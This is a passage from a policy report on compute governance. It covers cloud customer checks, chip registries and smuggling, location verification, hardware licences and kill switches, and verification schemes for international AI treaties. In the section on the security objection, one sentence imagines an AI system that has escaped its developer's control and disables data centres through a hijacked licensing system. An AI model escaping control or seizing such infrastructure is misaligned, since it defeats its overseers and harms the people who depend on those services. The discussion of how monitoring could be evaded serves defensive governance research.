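The United States came close to adopting such a scheme. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers from particular countries.

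Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal required identity checks on all foreign cloud customers, however little compute they used, but did not cover American ones. The customer checks would therefore have missed a dangerous model developed in the United States, although Biden's order required its developer to report it. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the trade group i2Coalition argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. This would have made the reports cheaper to produce, but removed the main advantage of asking a provider, its independent records.

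Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as neither enacted nor final.

American policy has since concentrated on keeping Chinese companies out of American cloud services. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). On 16 November the Department of Commerce went further and issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg describing it as an interim rule.

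This is closer to the ban that Egan and Heim opposed than to the monitoring they recommended. Providers must know who their customers are to obey it, so it may lead to better identity checks. But its purpose is to deny chips to a rival, and it does not help the government learn what American developers are training.

Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have a comparable scheme. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide the models, not on companies that rent out chips. The EU does require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy performance. According to Heim and colleagues, these reports include installed power, energy consumption and data traffic. These figures could help a regulator find large sites, but they do not identify customers or their workloads. In Britain, Whittlestone and colleagues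 proposed customer checks in their 2023 reply to the compute review, and the government's AI policy paper of the same year considered measuring compute as a way to govern large models. Neither led to a duty on cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers.

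## What can be built into AI chips or tracked about them?

Cloud companies can check only the customers who rent from them. A regulator would also need to know about smuggled chips and chips in private data centres. Researchers have therefore proposed tracking each chip from the factory onwards, or building in a "hardware-enabled mechanism", a function that reports on the chip's use or limits it. Some of these proposals need little more than a database and some software, while others depend on chips that nobody has made yet.

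### The chip registry

An international chip registry would hold an entry for every advanced AI chip. The entry might give the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it is in use, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. To keep the entry accurate, companies would have to report at four points in the chip's life:

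| Event | What the registry would record |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's identifier and model, and the factory that made it |
| Sale | The buyer, and where the buyer will install the chip |
| Transfer | Any new owner or location, including resale abroad |
| Disposal | Proof that the owner destroyed the chip |

A chip registry would keep a continuous record of who holds each chip, like the accounts that nuclear inspectors check for uranium. Mobile phone networks already use a similar system. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect phones listed as stolen. A regulator could use the chip registry to see who has enough chips for a large training run, and an inspector who found a chip could look up who was supposed to have it.

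A chip registry would require little new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates one as achievable in the near term. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023, so only a few companies would need to make the first entries. The main technical problem is giving each chip an identifier that can't be copied. One possible method identifies chips by the tiny accidental differences between them, but it needs more research. Factories would also have to report every chip they make, because nobody would notice if an unregistered chip went missing. AIGI addressed the manufacturing stage in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, published in April 2026.

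A registry contains only what owners report, however, and an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler will leave the old entry unchanged.

### The evidence on smuggling

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Like Epoch AI's estimate, this suggests smuggling on an industrial scale.

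All such estimates are uncertain because they depend on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Jacob Feldgoise, who studied chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists had uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice the known amount if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known amount if 90% is hidden.

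AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through a single Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to American senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

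Resellers are only part of the reason smuggling is hard to stop. Feldgoise also pointed out that factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police rarely have a chance to intercept them. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The government has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar thinks would still be too little.

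American authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But the devices can help only while they stay with the chips, and the authorities have to choose the right shipments in advance.

### Location checks

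A location check tests an owner's report by measuring how quickly the chip answers a message:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered.
3. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, the greatest possible distance is:

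distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Detours and busy networks slow the reply, so the chip may be much closer. A regulator who wanted an absolute limit would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km.

How much this reveals depends on where the server is. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away. A reply to a server in Hanoi would have to arrive in little more than 1 millisecond to rule out China, because the border is less than 150 km away. Testing the same chip from several servers narrows down its position, because it must be within range of all of them.

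IAPS estimates that such checks can locate a chip to within 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method. CSET's figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but it is easier to falsify and may not work inside a data centre. IAPS thinks delay checks could run as software on existing chips, and that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Ansari adds that the network would need several dozen servers.

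A successful check proves that the chip with a particular key was within a certain distance of the server when it answered, but not who is using the chip or why. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. To tell these uses apart, the regulator would need the customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies.

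Location checks based on response delay can't locate a chip that is switched off. Avellar warns that they reveal little during shipping and storage. A chip that doesn't respond may have been stolen, but it may also be broken or in storage. IAPS suggests that regulators investigate chips that stop reporting or whose delay suddenly changes, although a new network connection can also change the delay.

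CSET compared delay checks with other ways of locating chips, including in-person inspections, video inspections and companies' own inventory software. It judged that only delay checks and in-person inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that delay checks have serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. Avellar recommends using delay checks first, and sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. This would help a small agency decide where to send its inspectors, which seems a more realistic goal than continuously tracking every chip.

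### American law and Nvidia's software

The United States has recently allowed sales of some more advanced chips to China while tightening its rules in other ways. On 13 January 2026, BIS released a new licensing policy for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that these sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, but do not appear to have weakened China's drive to make its own chips. Washington still considers H200 sales case by case, but Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped making them.

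The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips that never enter China. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, explains that an overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. American export rules score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives an H100 about 16,000 points. If the remote access rule uses the same points, the limit would be about 750 H100s, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

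Congress is also close to requiring companies to track exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. The department could choose delay checks or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The bill would require only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so it would not force Nvidia to design new hardware.

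The annual defence bill includes a version of this requirement, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026. The bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House had not yet voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

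The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

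Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that buy its chips mainly to rent them out) outside the United States to use the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and data about the servers to assess whether chips are in authorised places.

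That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The requirement also applies to known customers, whereas many smuggled chips reach buyers through resellers. Still, a version of location checks is already running on a large number of chips, which largely answers the claim that such checks are infeasible.

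### Licences, network limits and joint approval

The registry and location checks only provide information. Other proposals would let an authority limit what a chip can do after its sale.

A *usage licence* would work like a subscription. The chip would hold a digital certificate signed by the authority and an allowance of computation that runs down with use. If the authority did not renew the licence, the chip would slow down or stop. In a design by RAND, an American research institute, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. The authority could refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved to a forbidden country, or of a developer that had not reported a large training run.

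For example, if each monthly licence allowed 10^21 FLOP, about what an H100 can do in that time, a developer would need 10,000 licences to reach the AI Act's threshold within a month. Like a cloud company's billing records, the licences would show how much compute the developer had, but not what it was for.

Some of the parts needed to meter and license the use of AI chips already exist. Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers can pay to unlock later. The H100 counts its operations and can prove that it is running genuine Nvidia software. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they are not secure enough to enforce a rule against the chip's owner. Before chips could enforce such a rule, engineers would have to build a meter and a licence check that remain reliable even when the owner tries to defeat them.

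Ansari describes two designs for building controls into AI chips. James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop an essential function if the licence ran out. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie and colleagues also propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG), in which a second processor, housed in a sealed enclosure, would check everything entering and leaving the AI chip. FlexHEG could apply more complicated rules than the security blocks, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari writes that neither design has been built or tested against physical attack.

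*Networking limits* are meant to stop people from combining chips into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model, without slowing smaller jobs. Chips would exchange data at full speed within an authorised group but slowly with chips outside it. One proposal, which developed from a request for ideas from BIS, would limit outside connections to 1 gigabyte per second. If chips in different groups were training a model with 70 billion parameters and had to exchange an update of 2 bytes per parameter, the update would total 140 gigabytes and take 140 seconds to send at that limit, whereas chips in ordinary training exchange results about once a second.

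No chip has such a limit built in. Before designing one, engineers would need to know which speed would prevent frontier training without severely hampering scientific computing, and Ansari found no published analysis of this. Training methods that exchange data less often would make any limit less effective. Ansari therefore considers built-in limits speculative, but thinks that restricting the size of clusters from outside the chip could be feasible in the near term.

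*Multiparty approval* would prevent any company or government from starting a very large training run alone. The chips would start the run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear launch procedures require two people. The parties might be a regulator and an independent auditor, or a group of governments in which all or a majority must agree.

Digital signatures are a mature technology, but almost everything else about multiparty approval is undecided. Someone would have to choose the signatories, protect their keys and decide what happens if one does not reply. The signatories would also need to learn enough about a planned run to judge its risks without learning the developer's secrets. No prototype exists, and Ansari calls the idea speculative.

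### The security objection

If a regulator can stop a chip remotely, someone else might be able to as well. A hacker who took over a licensing system could disable data centres around the world, including those that run essential services. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control might do the same. Even without an attack, a long fault at the licensing authority could stop renewals for every chip at once. Foreign buyers may also refuse to depend on hardware that another government can switch off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether even the milder measures in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology.

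Supporters of location checks reply that checking a chip's location does not require any control over the chip. IAPS says the checks would let owners make verifiable claims about a chip's approximate location, without allowing invasive, one-sided monitoring. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that the checks would also help exports, because without them the government must either restrict sales broadly, which encourages countries to buy Chinese chips, or allow more sales and accept more smuggling.

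This reply is persuasive for registries and for checks that only report a location. Thieves who stole the registry would learn where the world's AI chips are, a serious leak, but they could not turn any of them off. The reply no longer applies if regulators add "region locking", which disables or slows a chip whose location they can't confirm, an option IAPS discusses.

Licences are harder to defend. Their supporters can reduce the risk by publishing the security processor's design so that outsiders can look for flaws, or by requiring several governments to agree before anyone disables a chip. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out the second arrangement in detail, and considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because a few chip-producing states would hold power over everyone else's computing. Governments might also abuse that power, which better security would not prevent.

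Ansari also argues that protection against dishonest owners only has to make cheating cost more than complying, and leave evidence if a state tampers with its own chips. That standard is sensible for detecting cheating but too low for protecting a remote off-switch, because a single successful intrusion into the licensing system could affect millions of chips.

### How close the mechanisms are

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring compute, six for verifying claims about it and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale, from technology already in use to ideas with no clear route to a working version. Some appear at more than one level because they have an easier and a harder form. The main ratings are:

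| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; software that recognises training, if the provider cooperates; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near term | Customer checks; chip registries; location checks by software; remote checks using existing commercial security features; limits on cluster size from outside the chip |
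| Needs research and development | Secure counting of operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; FlexHEG; off-switches; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | Multiparty approval; networking limits inside the chip |

None of the mechanisms in the first row requires a new function in the chip. Ansari based the ratings on their own reading of published work and did not survey engineers. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Nvidia's announcement in November suggests that software location checks, at least, have moved closer to the first row since April.

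For functions inside the chip, Ansari relies on an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues. They expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and thought it would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. If companies began at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

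That could be too late. The plan relies on governments requiring chipmakers to add the mechanisms, which works only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks governments might keep this leverage until 2036 but could lose it by about 2032 if China's chip industry advances quickly and developers learn to spread training across many sites.

The second four years may be a cautious estimate. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year. If it did, and all new chips carried the mechanism, older chips would supply only about 6% of the total after two years. But the older chips would still work, and their owners could gather them in one place for a training run the mechanism was meant to prevent.

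Ansari advises governments to fund the research now but not to pass laws that assume it has already succeeded. Chip companies have little commercial reason to develop most of these functions, and the American bill gives them no new reason because it is limited to techniques that are already feasible. The delay matters most for agreements between rival states, because most of the mechanisms Ansari considers best suited to checking compliance with a treaty, other than physical inspection and controls on chip factories, are in the last two rows of the table.

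## How could countries check each other's use of compute?

Rival states may be able to check each other's use of compute without waiting for new chips. Much of the recent research on AI treaties concerns equipment that inspectors could attach to existing data centres. The research starts from the problem that a government is unlikely to limit its own AI development if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. The most thorough check would be to let foreign inspectors read the code, data and models in a country's data centres, but few governments would accept that for their most advanced systems, least of all for those their intelligence agencies use.

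The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they agreed to give up a whole class of missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Uppsala University (2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could do this without learning how the missiles worked, because they were looking for a large object of a known type.

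A forbidden computation is harder to recognise than a missile. Chips look the same whether the model they are training is banned or permitted, and the finished model is a file that can be sent over a network. Researchers therefore hope that cryptography can replace some of the visual checks that missile inspectors made. As Lawfare explains, one government could run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to another that the result was genuine, while revealing only the result.

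### The Oxford report

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to treaties in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AIGI. They considered five families of agreement and asked what states could verify immediately, and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. The table gives their verdicts, with shared rules split into two rows.

| Agreement | Example | Verifiable now? | After five years? |
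|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Telling another state about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Giving another state AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in a computer system | No | Maybe |
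| Shared rules for data centres | Limits on training or inference | No | Yes |
| Shared rules for AI weapons | Limits on what armed drones may do | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that gives away knowledge or chips has to accept some risk of misuse. Weapons are hard to check because they move around and armies keep their workings secret. The row on data centres matters most for compute governance, and its verdict changes from no to yes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists narrower facts that states could verify now or soon, including how much compute a country has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training and to inference.

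Harack and colleagues did not want a plan that would work only in favourable conditions, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what developers can do with a given amount of compute.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
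- Treaties may need to regulate even this secret work in detail.

On these assumptions, inspectors could not ignore small sites, and every check would have to protect military secrets.

The report recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since each has weaknesses. States can already spy on each other and use satellites to watch each other's building sites and power supplies. Inspectors can interview staff. Security functions inside chips can report what the chips are doing, and separate devices can collect similar information from outside, for example by recording network traffic.

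Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices than in new functions inside chips. New chip functions would spread slowly and might need the cooperation of both Nvidia and Huawei. It would also be very hard to show that a new function had no secret second purpose, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A separate device can be much simpler, and rival states could manufacture it together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think designing, building and installing such devices might take as little as several months.

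The rival states would combine these parts in a neutral data centre that they build and guard jointly. As a country's ordinary data centres ran, they would produce "cryptographic commitments" to the code, models and data they used. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string. The country would later send the encrypted files to the neutral data centre, which would check that they matched the commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules. The other country could supply secret tests. Both countries would see the results without seeing each other's files.

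Two kinds of hardware could produce the commitments. Some leading AI chips already have the confidential-computing features that cloud companies offer to customers, and these features could be adapted fairly quickly. New equipment could also be installed in the data centre's network to commit to all the traffic that passes through it. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the whole system. In either case, the two sides would have to inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

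The report concludes that states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made", but this is a judgement about engineering that nobody has yet done. The report acknowledges many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time needed for the network equipment, and calls for more research into whether confidential computing can resist extremely sophisticated hackers. The estimate of several months applies to the separate devices, not to the neutral data centre or the inspections.

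States would also have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre, how long to wait before checking sensitive work, and whether to exempt gaming chips. Harack and colleagues find the number of open questions encouraging, because negotiators with more to trade are more likely to reach a deal, but each question also gives a reluctant government another reason to refuse.

### Known data centres and hidden ones

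RAND researchers and two co-authors published a more technical overview in the same month. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They considered only large-scale computing, which they defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and divided verification into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the declared work really produced the declared models and outputs.
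2. Test whether the declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. Confirm that the chips in known data centres did nothing else.
4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

They then proposed six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually do all four tasks.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
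| Network taps | Devices intercept the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment near the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the work | Inspectors need separate trusted computers and ways to detect faked work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
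| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence | Agencies spy on other countries | Hard for anyone else to check |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and each failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. A government that controls a site and intimidates its staff might defeat several layers at once, so the true chance of missing a violation would be higher. But that government would still have to get past the monitoring equipment and keep many people quiet.

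The personnel layers could be ready first because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified with the other three layers, but they expect that cheats could evade these layers until engineers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. If the same system can shut down a violator's chips, they suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown.

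*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, is more pessimistic about one of the four tasks. It compares eight proposals, including the two 2025 reports, and divides enforcement into three problems: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. Most of the proposals concentrate on monitored sites.

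Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could control monitored sites, because in the worst case they could cut the power. They also think states could track new chips while so few companies can make them, or halt production if tracking failed. Hidden sites are the weak point, and the difficulty depends on size:

- A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which few American commercial buildings of that size have.
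- A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets.
- A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

In a test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test used sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberately concealed sites could hold 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

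Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on the treaty's limit on training. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about three days but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. With a limit of 10^24, sites of 1,000 chips would also matter, because they could reach it in a month. The strictest treaties are therefore the hardest to verify, because countries would have to find sites that are hard to tell apart from ordinary buildings such as supermarkets.

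The three studies agree that verification should start with hardware, that no single method is good enough, and that much of the equipment still needs development. Their agreement is not fully independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both 2025 reports, and Koopmanschap and Barten relied partly on those reports to describe what monitoring can do.

The main disagreement is about small sites. Baker and colleagues leave them out. Harack and colleagues assume that they matter but rely on satellites and spies to find undeclared ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten give good reasons to think this would often fail. Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism about monitored sites also needs qualifying, because they did not consider how the United States and China would check that each was properly policing its own companies. It is much easier to imagine a country letting its own inspectors cut a site's power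 than letting a rival's inspectors do so.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Engineers have begun to build one of the methods in these reports, called recomputation. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the work a data centre says it has done and see whether they get the same results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes such a system. In outline, recomputation works as follows:

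1. Technicians fit network taps to the cables that carry data between machines. The taps record the traffic, or cryptographic fingerprints of it.
2. The operator logs every job, including the model, the inputs, the outputs, the chips and the time. It regularly gives the inspector a commitment to the log, and can't change an entry afterwards without the inspector noticing.
3. The inspector chooses entries at random. Because the operator has already committed to the log, it can't tidy up only the entries that the inspector will check.
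4. The operator releases the data for those entries to a few trusted computers, which both sides have examined and which have no outside connection. These computers confirm that the data match the commitment and the recorded traffic, then rerun the jobs.
5. Software compares the new results with the logged ones and reports whether they agree within a set tolerance. The inspector sees this verdict but not the data.

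A tolerance is necessary because two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results. Chips round their results and do not always add numbers in the same order. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and then does the same with the second 0.4, so the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Such differences can build up during training because each step starts from the result of the last. Honest operators would fail the check if the tolerance were too narrow, but a cheat might be able to substitute a slightly different model if it were too wide.

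Random sampling keeps the cost down. Suppose that a fraction f of the logged work is false and the inspector checks n random entries, each representing the same amount of compute. The probability of finding at least one false entry is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work is false, 300 checks give:

P = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

With 300 checks, the inspector has about a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of its work, whether the log has a million entries or a billion. Rarer violations take more checks. The number needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of work falsified, so the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to catch an operator that falsified 0.1%.

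Even a small fraction of a large data centre's work can be enough to violate a treaty. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 1% of that would be enough to train a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At a site as large as Colossus 2, training the same model would take only about 0.05% of the year's work, and the inspector would need about 5,600 checks, which is still a tiny share of the jobs such a site runs.

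The formula assumes that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding a 1% violation. If one honest entry in 100 fell outside the tolerance, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms, so inspectors would have to investigate failures before accusing anyone.

Instead of having its work rerun, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that it ran a job correctly without giving its data even to a trusted computer. These proofs have required far too much computation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* cites a system that needed more than eight minutes to prove a model's results for 20 images. *A system overview* treats the method as a future option in case it improves.

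Researchers also disagree about what to check first. If inspectors could confirm that a data centre was only running permitted models (inference), states could pause training without shutting the data centre down. Checking training is technically harder but would let some training continue under agreed limits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks the field is leaning towards checking inference and warns against putting most of its technical and political effort into that.

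### Work that nobody logged

Sampling log entries can find only false entries. If an operator trains a forbidden model and leaves it out of the log, random checks won't find it because there is no entry to check.

In a known data centre, network taps are the main defence against this. Taps on all the cables would pick up the traffic of a large training run, and inspectors would see that it matched no entry in the log. But they would need to be sure they had found every cable, and the taps could miss a small job that stayed inside one machine. The same working paper therefore adds memory wiping, to erase anything a machine is secretly storing, and resource accounting.

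Resource accounting means comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done in the time. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate this, but the estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. If an operator's chips ran at 40% of their top speed but it reported 30%, it could leave a quarter of the work out of the log. The claim would be believable, since both figures are normal for training. Baker and colleagues list calculating the best achievable speed for a given job as an unsolved problem.

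Equipment in known data centres provides no information about unknown ones. States would still need satellites, informants and chip registries to find those, and would have trouble finding the smaller sites.

### The first pilots

The research has moved from papers to small tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verification in May 2026. Two companies have since described systems they are building.

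Amodo, a British hardware engineering firm, is working on recomputation. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, a method of checking a model's outputs, on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The description gives no measured results or source of funding. The firm is also working on power analysis, memory wiping and the design of the taps. In an early test of memory wiping, it reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, which would be far too slow and incomplete for routine inspections.

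Lucid Computing, a start-up, is building a test site in a European research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* explains that the first version will use two servers with eight H100 chips each, and will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. The operator will declare each job in advance. A separate device will compare the declaration with signed readings of power use and network activity, then issue a receipt. Unlike Amodo's pilot, this version does not rerun the work, although Lucid also plans to develop recomputation.

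The most useful feature of Lucid's project is its outside testing. Experts at the institute will attack the system with faked power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. Lucid will not see their plan beforehand, and the results will become public even if they are bad. Governments fund both the institute and the attackers, but Lucid does not say in its description who pays for its own share of the work.

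Lucid has published targets for the 18-month project but no results yet. It wants to detect any unauthorised move of the chips, and to use their power consumption to estimate their computing work to within 10%. That would be accurate enough for 16 chips, but a 10% error for Colossus 2 would equal the work of nearly 150,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two days. At that scale, a power estimate could support other evidence but could not rule out a violation by itself.

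Lucid says that nobody has worked out how to scale the project's system from two servers to 100,000 chips, that the system can't check undeclared compute, and that it is not fit for a treaty. Lucid also quotes Amodo's assessment of the whole field, which says there has been significant progress on the algorithms for recomputation, but that securing the trusted computers, installing taps and carrying out physical audits are all behind schedule. When Amodo wrote the assessment, nobody had started attacking a recomputation system to find its flaws.

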